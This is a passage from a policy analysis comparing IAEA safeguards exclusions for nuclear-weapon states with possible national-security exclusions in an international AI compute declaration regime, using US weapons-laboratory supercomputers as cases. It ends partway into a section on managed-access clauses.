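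In 2019, three states kept IAEA inspectors out of areas inside declared nuclear facilities. National authorities had indicated that these areas held no nuclear material, but the IAEA reported that it could not verify this without access. An inspector at a weapons laboratory who was told that the covered machines ran only weapons simulations would face much the same problem, unless the parties had agreed on inspection methods designed for secret objects.

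## Judging what inspection with exclusions can prove

Inspectors who cannot enter some places can still report accurately on the others, as the IAEA does each year for the five nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, none of them a nuclear-weapon state. For the five, its conclusion covered only "nuclear material in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied." According to Elbalad, an Egyptian news site, the 2025 conclusions again covered all material in 75 states and only selected facilities in the five.

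| Kind of state | Number in 2024 | What the IAEA concluded | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | Anything that inspections, declarations and outside information all missed |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities | Whether the state has undeclared material or activities |
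| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities | Whether the state has undeclared material or activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Material, facilities and other items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities | Everything else in the country |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left as the agreements allow | Everything else in the country, and the use of any material withdrawn |

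The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 15 states, whose agreements contain an outdated text that suspends most of its inspection rights.

### The gap between the two conclusions

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA must also have found no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Its staff compare the state's accounts and declarations with inspection results, published information and information from third parties. Finding no sign of a secret plant does not prove that there is none, so the conclusion is still a judgement, but it covers the whole country.

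For a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA's conclusion requires only that it saw no sign of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" of material it had under safeguards. Suppose such a state has 100 tonnes of plutonium, with 10 of them in selected facilities, and inspectors account for all 10. The IAEA's conclusion would be true whether the other 90 tonnes were in storage, in reactor fuel or in new warheads.

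The conclusion is weak even about the 10 tonnes. If the state gives notice and ships four tonnes to a warhead plant, the IAEA can still correctly report that the material stayed in peaceful activities or was withdrawn as the agreement allows. The IAEA's statement for 2023 implies that China or the United States withdrew something that year, as in 2022.

Most of the states the IAEA is meant to reassure may never learn what left a selected facility, even though the IAEA itself can know. Under Article 5 of the US agreement, in the text published by the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the IAEA may publish even summary information on safeguarded material only if its board decides to and the United States agrees.

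In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the IAEA reported no sign of "diversion" in the four nuclear-weapon states where it had applied safeguards that year. It used the same word in its statement for 2018, which covered all five nuclear-weapon states. By the statement for 2021, the IAEA had replaced "diversion" with "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards," which fits the agreements better because they permit withdrawals with notice.

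### What the agreements have achieved

Supporters of these agreements can argue first that the offers of 1967 helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. The evidence is fairly good, but it concerns the promise of inspections more than the inspections themselves. The treaty had been in force for more than ten years when inspections under the US agreement began in 1981. Withdrawing the offers now would presumably revive the old complaint, so they may still have some benefit, but the history does not show that inspecting any particular plant today achieves much.

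A second claim, that the agreements share the commercial burden of inspection, was partly true in the 1980s. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the IAEA began in 1981 with two American commercial reactors and one fuel plant. Until 1988, it switched to a different fuel plant and two different reactors about every two years. By the end of 1984, it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for accounting reports. The agreement requires the IAEA to use the same procedures as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons, so an American fuel maker under inspection faced roughly the same burden as a German competitor. Reactor operators were much less likely to be inspected, because the IAEA inspected only two commercial reactors at a time.

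Australia and several other states wanted every facility on the American list to carry some of the burden, at least by sending reports. The IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the final arrangement let it choose which facilities would report. By 2020, only four commercial plants sent reports, and none had regular inspections. The burden on American industry is now very light, partly because the IAEA wanted to limit its own workload.

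The IAEA's reasons for selecting facilities have also changed. In 1976, its Director General told the board that the agency would look for advanced designs and plants that mattered in international competition. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA lists three factors: obligations under the state's other agreements, useful experience with new methods or equipment, and savings from checking exports before they leave. The list does not include equal treatment of competitors, which was the original purpose of the offers. However, the three factors are only examples, and the American regulator still mentions international commerce as a reason for selection.

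The claim that the IAEA can try out methods has better support. From August 1983 to July 1985, the agency applied safeguards at the Portsmouth gas centrifuge plant in Ohio. Its inspectors could enter the cascade halls, where connected centrifuges enrich uranium, without warning but only a limited number of times. Surprise visits make it harder for an operator to secretly rearrange the pipes to produce uranium for bombs, and limiting the visits helps protect the centrifuges' design. The trial ended after the Energy Department cancelled the project and removed the nuclear material.

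An American plant suited this kind of trial because a mistake by the inspectors could not have let a new country build a bomb. But the benefit to inspections elsewhere is hard to measure, because the IAEA's conclusions about other countries do not show where it learned its methods.

The IAEA also uses the additional protocols in the five nuclear-weapon states to collect information that could strengthen its conclusions about states without nuclear weapons. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the United States was the first of the five to host a complementary access visit. But the IAEA made no such visits in any of them in 2019, so any information it collected under the protocols that year came from declarations.

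### Complaints about fairness, symbolism and cost

The Non-Aligned Movement demands safeguards on all nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states, repeating an old complaint of discrimination. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the IAEA does not have access to every nuclear facility in the five states, or in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, India had 16 facilities under safeguards or holding safeguarded material in 2022, while the five nuclear-weapon states had ten between them.

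Japan shows how much more inspection a state without nuclear weapons has to accept. Japan and the IAEA jointly operate a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026) welcomed the IAEA's conclusion, drawn every year since 2004, that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. France also has a reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, but the IAEA reaches no conclusion about the French nuclear programme as a whole.

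The United States and Britain can reply that they make their civil facilities eligible for IAEA inspection, and France that Euratom inspects all its civil material. These are fairly good answers to a suspicion that the five nuclear-weapon states are hiding civil plants, but they don't answer the complaint about unequal inspection, because the IAEA inspects so few of the eligible facilities. Adrian Fisher made a more fundamental argument in 1966, that such inspections serve no purpose while a state keeps making material for weapons. On that view, the unfairness comes from the treaty, and more inspectors would not remove it.

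Critics also have a strong argument, based on the yearly conclusions, that the inspections are symbolic. A clean inspection result is informative only if the state had some reason to cheat and a fair chance of being caught. A nuclear-weapon state that wants its plutonium back can withdraw it by giving notice, so it has little reason to take it secretly. One would therefore expect clean findings every year whether or not the state was making new warheads.

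The best reply is that the United States always meant its offer as a demonstration, so the agreement should be judged by whether it still persuades other states that the treaty treats them fairly. The Non-Aligned Movement's repeated demands suggest that many remain unpersuaded.

The complaint about money is weaker, at least for now. In 2023, the IAEA spent €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from extra contributions on nuclear verification. It safeguarded ten selected facilities in the five states that year. The IAEA says its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024. Enrichment and reprocessing plants need far more attention than most places, so the five states' share of the cost could be several times their share of the facilities, but it is probably still small.

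The complaints about symbolism and cost also conflict. The inspections are cheap because there are so few of them, and making them less symbolic would require the IAEA to spend much more. Its workload has already grown faster than its resources. The money for more inspections in nuclear-weapon states might have to come from inspections in countries where diverting material would break the treaty.

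Many states without nuclear weapons want every civil plant in the five states placed under full safeguards. This would make the burden more equal, but by itself it would do little to control weapons, because each state could still withdraw material with notice and make more at military plants. Inspectors would have a rule to enforce if the five states were also banned from moving civil material into weapons and from making new material for weapons. Governments have discussed a production ban for decades without concluding a treaty.

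### Sharing a burden and obeying a limit

The agreements with nuclear-weapon states reassure other countries that the burden of inspection is shared. They do not test whether a nuclear-weapon state is obeying a limit, because they set no limit on its weapons or the material it may use for them. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation confirms that the American offer "does not contain any limitations on use of nuclear material by the United States."

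A national security exclusion does little harm to an agreement about sharing burdens, because foreign fuel companies never competed with American warhead plants.

The same exclusion can make a limit impossible to verify. Suppose five states agree to hold no more than 50 tonnes of plutonium each, and inspectors count 30 tonnes in one state's open facilities but cannot inspect its weapons plants, which it has excluded. The state is within the limit if those plants hold 10 tonnes but far above it if they hold 40, and measuring the 30 tonnes more accurately would not show which is true. Inspectors can confirm compliance only if they can show that the excluded plants hold no more than 20 tonnes. In general, if they have counted an amount *V* against a limit *L*, they must show that the excluded amount is at most *L* − *V*.

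Inspectors could still prove a violation if they found 55 tonnes in the open facilities. But a state that meant to cheat would put the surplus where inspectors could not go, so inspecting only the open facilities is a poor safeguard.

Exclusions can weaken a limit on a single activity even more than a limit on a total. If an AI agreement banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an excluded computer that sustained 10^19 FLOP per second could complete a run of that size in about 116 days. This could happen even if the computer were a tiny fraction of the country's AI compute and inspectors had an accurate count of all the rest.

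The United States came closest to letting inspectors test a limit when President Bill Clinton announced in September 1993 that it would place surplus weapons material under safeguards. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the aim was to demonstrate the "transparency and irreversibility" of dismantling weapons. Inspections can support transparency because the IAEA can check that the material is still there, but they cannot ensure irreversibility while the agreement lets the United States withdraw the material. The IAEA would probably learn of a withdrawal, which has some value, but could not prevent it.

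### Four questions about any exclusion

An exclusion that is acceptable in one agreement may ruin another, so exclusions are best judged case by case. Four questions help to do this.

1. Who decides what is excluded? Under the US nuclear agreements, the United States does. That is acceptable if the aim is to share burdens. If the aim is to enforce a limit, the state being checked also controls how much inspectors can check, and other parties would want either a say in the decision or firm answers to the remaining questions.

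2. Can other parties see that something is missing? The American eligible facilities list shows some of its gaps, while the additional protocol declarations show none. A visible gap at least lets other parties ask about it and try to estimate its size. An invisible one can make an incomplete total look complete.

3. How large can the excluded part grow? The US safeguards agreement sets a minimum for the material under safeguards but no maximum for the military side. To verify a limit, inspectors need a maximum for the excluded part and some way to check it from outside.

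4. How fast can things move into the excluded part? Under the US safeguards agreement, a day's notice or less seems to be enough. A long notice period would give inspectors time to make a final measurement and other governments time to respond. Without one, a total that was correct at the last inspection may be wrong by the time anyone relies on it.

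## Sorting the weapons laboratories' computers by the safeguards rules

The American weapons laboratories publish details of their largest computers, including chip counts, electricity use and whether a machine is on a classified network. These details are enough to sort the machines by the American exclusion rules. The results are inferences, because the safeguards agreements deal with nuclear material and related work and do not require anyone to declare a computer.

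### Which machines do secret work

*New Account Setup*, a guide for new users at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, describes the laboratory's three computing environments. The Open Computing Facility is for unclassified work. The Secure Computing Facility is for classified work and is open only to people with a Q clearance, which the Energy Department requires for access to nuclear weapons secrets. A separate network for secret national security information has its own supercomputers, including Pinot.

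The laboratory's flagship, El Capitan, is in the Secure Computing Facility. It has 46,080 accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and can draw 36 megawatts (MW), according to LLNL. In November 2024 it came first in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Tuolumne, on the open network, is built from the same parts and is a tenth of the size. Sandia has a smaller machine of the same design, El Dorado.

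The main AI machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) is Venado. Researchers used it in its first year to study materials, disease and power grids, and it moved to a classified network in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at all three weapons laboratories.

Los Alamos is also preparing a classified machine called Mission and an unclassified one called Vision. LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory announces 2 new supercomputers* (2025) gave 2027 as the start date for both, but LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives the expected timing of full deployment as 2027 and 2028. The first part of Mission, Starlight, is due later in 2026. A third new machine, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's own research programme.

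| Machine | Laboratory | Size | Network | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 46,080 accelerators; 36 MW | Classified since March 2025 | Simulation for NNSA |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 4,608 accelerators; 3.6 MW | Open | Unclassified work |
| rzAdams | Livermore | 512 accelerators; 0.4 MW | Unclassified, with tighter access | Unclassified work |
| El Dorado | Sandia | 1,536 accelerators; 1.2 MW | Not given in LLNL's comparison | Not given in LLNL's comparison |
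| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, plus 920 without accelerators | Classified since 2025 | National security science, such as how plutonium ages |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Not announced | Classified | Simulation and AI for national security, replacing a machine called Crossroads |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Not announced | Unclassified | Research on materials, energy, medicine and national security |

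### Companies' models and companies' machines

In August 2025, Venado began running OpenAI's reasoning models on the classified network. LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025) identifies the model as o3. NNSA's announcement describes researchers using finished models and does not mention training new ones. An AI declaration regime that counted only training runs would therefore miss this work, while one that counted chips would need a rule for Venado.

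Secret work is also moving onto computers that companies supply. In June 2026, NNSA set up a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA 2026). Its uses include product design, simulation and data analysis. NNSA had already used its weapons budget to pay for a $10 million AI pilot in a classified Amazon cloud, part of a $30 million contract, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. Microsoft offers the Energy Department cloud computing for work at levels from unclassified to Secret.

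NNSA's reason is that it can no longer keep up by itself. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes Brandon Williams, the agency's head, as saying the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI. For 30 years NNSA was the leading customer for the world's fastest computers, but companies now invest far more in AI than the government does.

Much of this work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Energy Secretary to build one platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems. The platform must support large-scale training of AI models and comply with classification rules. The order also gave the secretary 90 days to identify the computing available for the platform,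 including from industry.

The Genesis Mission has both civil and military uses. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). But NNSA also used Genesis to develop Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it calls a national security innovation (NNSA, 2026). Membership of the Genesis platform is therefore a poor guide to whether an exclusion should cover a computer.

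The Energy Department also wants companies to build AI data centres on its land. It lists four chosen sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River. It asked for proposals at three of them in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In July 2026, the department announced a partnership with several power companies and an investor to redevelop part of Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026).

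Savannah River matters most here because the site also processes tritium for warheads. NNSA offered companies ten tracts there, totalling 3,103 acres. Private partners are to build and operate the data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. In July 2026, NNSA chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, with about 2 gigawatts of power generation beside it. This is not a final award (NNSA, 2026).

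### Four computers under two tests

The Energy Department excludes only what managed access cannot protect, while the Defense Department excludes almost anything connected with military capability and some of what is located nearby. The Defense Department's test matters only where it has an interest, so the table assumes that it pays for some of the computing or has secret work nearby.

| Computer | Energy Department's test | Defense Department's test |
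|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, a classified weapons computer | Exclude | Exclude |
| Tuolumne, an unclassified machine on the same site | Declare, if inspectors can reach it without seeing secret work | Exclude |
| Venado, moved from open to classified work | Declare before the move, exclude after it | Exclude before and after the move |
| A company's data centre at Savannah River | Declare, if managed access protects the rest of the site | Exclude if in doubt; otherwise decide after a security assessment |

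The two departments would agree on **El Capitan**, but the result is odd because LLNL has already published the number and type of chips and how much electricity they use. The secrets are in the programs and data, which the laboratory could protect by logging off and keeping inspectors away from the screens. An Energy Department official could reasonably argue that inspectors could count the cabinets without learning anything about a warhead.

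That argument would probably fail under the present rules, because the United States declares only unclassified activities and El Capitan's main activity is classified. The declaration would therefore omit the machine, even the facts published on the laboratory's website. The nuclear rules sort places mainly by the activity there, while an AI agreement might require states to declare only computing capacity.

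The case for declaring Tuolumne is strong. LLNL has a procedure for giving foreign citizens accounts on its open machines, so the work on them is unlikely to be very sensitive. The remaining concern is that inspectors might pass classified equipment on the way to the machine room. If staff can find a route that avoids it, Tuolumne meets the Energy Department's test.

The Defense Department's test could reverse this if the military paid for even one unclassified project among many on Tuolumne. The problem will be greater on Vision, because Los Alamos plans to use it for unclassified national security research and to let several groups share it at once. A rule that excludes whole machines would exclude a cancer researcher's share of the computing along with a military user's.

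Declaring Tuolumne would also help other parties estimate what El Capitan can do. Tuolumne has nine computing cabinets and El Capitan has 90, with the same number of chips per cabinet. Inspectors could measure Tuolumne's speed and electricity use and multiply by ten. The estimate would be wrong if Livermore had quietly changed El Capitan's hardware, but a large change would probably alter the machine's demand for power or cooling.

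NNSA says it always planned to move Venado to a secure network after a period of open science. Livermore did much the same with El Capitan. Administrators gained access in June 2024, the first users then worked on the open network, and the machine moved to classified work in March 2025, according to LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*. Livermore's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (2013) reports that Sequoia, an earlier flagship, made the same move, while a smaller version called Vulcan continued with unclassified research.

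Under the Energy Department's test, such a machine belongs in the declaration while it is open and is removed when it moves to classified work. The United States has the right to remove machines this way, but the timing could make the declaration nearly useless. The annual update is due by 15 May, and El Capitan's first users arrived after that date in 2024 and the machine had moved to classified work by that date in 2025. A yearly list of the computers then open to unclassified work would never have included it, even though it was the world's top-ranked supercomputer for part of that time.

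Either a declaration covering the whole previous year or a duty to report large computers during construction would have caught it once.

The Defense Department's test would probably exclude a machine like Venado from the start if the department had helped pay for it with military use in mind. The two tests could also lead to different results if Los Alamos erased Venado's secret data, replaced its storage and returned it to open science. The Energy Department could declare the machine once managed access was enough. But the Defense Department's rules and the 2006 statute also cover former military work, so a cautious reviewer could exclude it permanently.

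If Amentum signs a lease for the data centre at Savannah River and rents its computers to ordinary customers, the work inside would have no obvious national security significance. The remaining concern would be what inspectors might see of neighbouring facilities. The government could deal with most of that by giving the data centre its own entrance and keeping inspectors on an agreed road.

The answer also depends on how officials read the word "site" in the statute's ban. If "site" means all of Savannah River, the tritium work there could rule out a private data centre miles away. American practice suggests a narrower boundary, since the IAEA inspects K-Area without access to the rest of Savannah River.

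The Defense Department would become involved if it rented some of the computers or had work nearby. It can allow a contractor's work to be declared, so exclusion would not be automatic. But missing information leads to exclusion, and a cloud company may be slow to explain which customer is using which machine.

### The same computers in Britain and France

Britain and France would sort their computers under different clauses. The government-owned Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds British warheads, so ministers would have a security reason for excluding most of its computing. They could instead exclude only the weapons machines and declare a separate computer for work with universities. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs French warheads but also does civil research, and it runs an open computing centre near its weapons division at Bruyères-le-Châtel, outside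 Paris. Because the CEA runs both, it could move staff, spare parts and perhaps whole cabinets between them without a sale or delivery that outsiders might notice. Under its agreement, France could declare only the open centre, or neither facility, without giving a reason.

### What El Capitan could train in 30 days

An excluded computer matters more if it is large enough to train a powerful AI model. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

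total FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Training programs always lose some speed while chips wait for data or for each other. The examples here assume 30%, which is a guess about El Capitan's utilisation.

Sources disagree on the machine's peak speed. AMD, which makes the chips, lists each at 980.6 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training. For 46,080 chips, this comes to about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. LLNL's figure for the whole machine in the same kind of arithmetic is 1.8 × 10^19, about 40% as much. The gap is too large to be rounding, so it is safer to calculate with both figures.

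Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. With AMD's figure and 30% utilisation, the sum is:

46,080 × (9.806 × 10^14) × 0.30 × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

| Utilisation | 30 days, using AMD's peak for each chip | 30 days, using LLNL's peak for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

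Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At 30% utilisation, El Capitan would need about 17 days to do that much computation by AMD's figure, or about 42 days by LLNL's. Tuolumne would need ten times as long.

These numbers hold only if one training run uses the whole machine, nothing breaks for a month and the software works well across all the chips. The exact number of accelerators matters much less. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 instead of 46,080, which would lower every result by about 3%.

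None of this is evidence that Livermore has trained such a model. El Capitan's publicly documented early work is mostly physics. LeGendre and Bertsch highlight three unclassified fluid simulations that used 2,048 or 4,096 of the machine's 11,520 nodes (separate computing units with four accelerators each). The acceptance tests included a neural network program, but also programs for cosmology, molecules and climate. Training AI on the whole machine for 30 days would also leave no capacity during that time for weapons simulations, which are the reason Livermore has it.

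NNSA has nevertheless asked companies for information on developing AI models on classified systems and on preparing training data, with the aim of building "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering." Such models may need far less computing than GPT-4 did, but the request suggests that AI training at the laboratories is not purely hypothetical. An outside government could not check how large the training runs were.

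At 30% utilisation, El Capitan would sustain 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, close to the speed of the excluded computer in the earlier example. At that rate, a training run would take roughly three to seven months to exceed a ban's limit of 10^26 FLOP.

### The laboratories or the companies

El Capitan is small by the standards of commercial AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from September, puts the largest data center in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, which is 26 times El Capitan's peak power. The four machines in LLNL's comparison, including the one at Sandia, together draw at most 41 MW, less than 5% of Colossus 2's power.

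Electricity use is a crude measure of computing, because a data centre's figure may include cooling and newer chips do more with each watt. Los Alamos expects each Nvidia chip in Mission and Vision to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado, so about 210 of them could match Venado's 2,560. The laboratories' share could grow quickly once these machines arrive, although companies are also buying new chips. For now, if Colossus 2 did only as much computing per watt as El Capitan, it could do 30 days of El Capitan's training in a little over a day.

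Excluding only the laboratories' own machines would therefore remove a small part of American AI compute from a declaration. National security work is spreading to commercial computers, so an exclusion for anything "associated with" that work could remove far more.

Suppose a company uses 5% of a 946 MW data centre for classified contracts. That part would draw about 47 MW, more than the four machines in LLNL's comparison combined. If the government excluded only that part, the gap would roughly double. If it excluded the whole data centre, the gap would be about 24 times as large as before, and 95% of the newly hidden computing would be commercial work.

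As worded, the US safeguards agreement would allow the government to exclude the whole data centre. A company that disliked inspections would then have a reason to seek a small classified contract. The government might also find it easier to exclude a building than to track which machines in it do secret work, especially if the operator moves jobs between them to keep every chip in use.

There are fairly good reasons to expect less than this. Amazon describes its government cloud as purpose-built, and physically separate machines are easy to exclude without affecting the rest. The United States has also made narrow exclusions before, at two fuel plants. Public spending on commercial AI for weapons work is still small. The $30 million Amazon contract is less than a thousandth of the $50 billion that, according to FedScoop, the company has promised to spend on AI and supercomputing for the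 federal government. Most of that spending may have nothing to do with weapons, but much of what it buys could still pass the Defense Department's test for exclusion.

The laboratories are the more certain gap, because their classified machines exist and both departments would exclude them. Commercial compute is the larger potential gap and is easier to enlarge. Williams described government purchases of computers as taking five to seven years, but a contract for time on a company's existing machines could bring those machines within the exclusion much sooner.

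## Drafting a rule for classified computers in an AI declaration regime

Researchers have already drafted rules that would require states to declare their AI compute. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and sets out the coalition's rules in 15 articles, none of which contains a national security exclusion.

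### What the proposals say about military computers

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Within 120 days, each state must also register every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The state must list the location, type and number of chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the coalition's technical body. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so the large machines at the weapons laboratories would be on the register.

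Under the draft's Article VII, the technical body would adapt its checks to how sensitive a site is for national security, perhaps by using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access. In their notes, Scher and colleagues accept that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify that their data centres are not doing dangerous AI work. The draft leaves the method to later negotiation. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. In the US Defense Department's nuclear review, by contrast, doubt leads to exclusion from safeguards.

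A weapons laboratory would have particular trouble with the rule on training. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must give written approval, and the state must give the technical body supervised access to all the training data. The notes list classified data among the things that access controls should protect, which suggests that inspectors would see some of it. At the speeds estimated earlier, El Capitan would reach 10^22 FLOP in 12 to 31 minutes, so almost any serious training there would need approval. US law on nuclear weapons secrets would probably prevent the laboratory from showing the data.

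The draft has no exclusion clause, but it gives the two leading powers something close to one. A state that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

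A threshold can also exempt a laboratory without mentioning national security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often use thresholds such as 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. El Capitan's peak speed is below the cluster threshold, so a rule with only that threshold would not apply to it, even though the machine could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about nine to 21 days.

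Another approach, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to keep AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where inspecting them and tracking their chips may be much harder. This would suit commercial data centres, although one is planned for the sensitive site at Savannah River. It would not help with a laboratory's own machines, which are there because of the secret work.

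### Exemptions in existing AI law

Existing AI law exempts military work much more freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. But Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whether a ministry or a private company does the work.

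The word "exclusively" makes this exemption much narrower than the American wording, "associated with." A system with both civil and military uses stays within the AI Act. In the earlier example of a data centre with 5% classified work, a rule modelled on the Act would exclude only the machines used solely for classified work, rather than the whole building.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members beyond the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also does not require a state to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests," on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. "Related to" is about as loose as "associated with," and the convention does not require states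 to report how often they use the exemption.

Neither text would be a good model for an agreement between rivals. Both mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI, and governments do not rely on them to check each other's military strength. A gap that is tolerable in such texts could defeat a limit on training runs.

### Full exclusion on the American model

The sample clauses here and in the next four sections are illustrations, and their numbers are placeholders. The first follows the US nuclear agreements:

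> Each Party shall declare all AI compute on its territory, except facilities, locations and information associated with activities that it determines to have direct national security significance.

A rival would learn the size of the civil sector but nothing about the rest, except what it could infer if a data centre it already knew about were missing from the declaration. The US nuclear list allows the same kind of inference.

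That inference is the state's main risk, and the clause would otherwise burden it very little. The clause is easy to abuse. The state could use small classified contracts to hide commercial data centres, or buy new chips for excluded sites without declaring them. Changing "associated with" to "used exclusively for" would prevent the first abuse but not the second.

### A list that the state chooses

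France, Russia and China would recognise the second form from their own safeguards agreements:

> Each Party shall declare the AI compute in the facilities that it designates, and may change its designations at any time.

As in those agreements, a rival could learn nothing from a facility's absence from the declaration, so the state would risk little by omitting one. A state that wanted to cheat could do nearly everything it wanted without abusing the clause.

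A list may still be useful as a first step. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections, for instance, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues also describe a possible path that starts with limited declarations. But they doubt that voluntary submission of chips could ultimately give enough assurance, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

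### A declared total without details

The third clause makes the size of the gap public:

> Each Party shall declare the number and type of AI chips that it withholds from inspection on national security grounds, and shall give 60 days' notice of any increase. It shall not use these chips for a training run above the agreed limit. It need not declare their location or purpose.

The closest precedent is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard text for safeguards agreements with states without nuclear weapons. INFCIRC/153 bans the use of nuclear material in bombs but not in military reactors, and paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a naval reactor. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material, agree with the IAEA on when safeguards will stop and resume, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity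 and composition of the material outside safeguards. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

Paragraph 14 is a useful model because it combines a declared total with a promise about use and a route back to inspection. It is almost untested, however. No state had brought such an arrangement into force by 2025, although Brazil had begun discussing one with the IAEA and Australia expected to need one for its planned submarines. The approach also suits chips less well, because fuel inside a submarine reactor is hard to put to another use quickly, while a computer can switch from running a simulation to training an AI model in the same afternoon.

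A rival would learn how large the excluded part was and when it grew, which would reveal a little, since a sudden increase might point to a new weapons programme. The state could abuse the rule by reporting a false number. Inspectors could partly check the number against sales records because, as Scher and colleagues note, even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

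Inspectors could also count server racks at a laboratory's gate without going in. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a similar method. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch designated former missile plants from the outside and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, though, so someone could evade the count by bringing them in by car, a few at a time.

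A declared total is far more useful with a cap. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in training. At that rate, about 3,200 of them would take a year to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the agreement banned runs of that size, a cap of around 3,000 chips would make the excluded computers fairly harmless, at least until developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. But by the earlier estimates, El Capitan alone has the training capacity of roughly 5,000 to 14,000 H100s. A cap that low would force the United States either to open the machine to some form of inspection or to refuse the agreement.

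### Every site declared, with managed access

The fourth clause brings inspectors to the classified site but limits what they can see:

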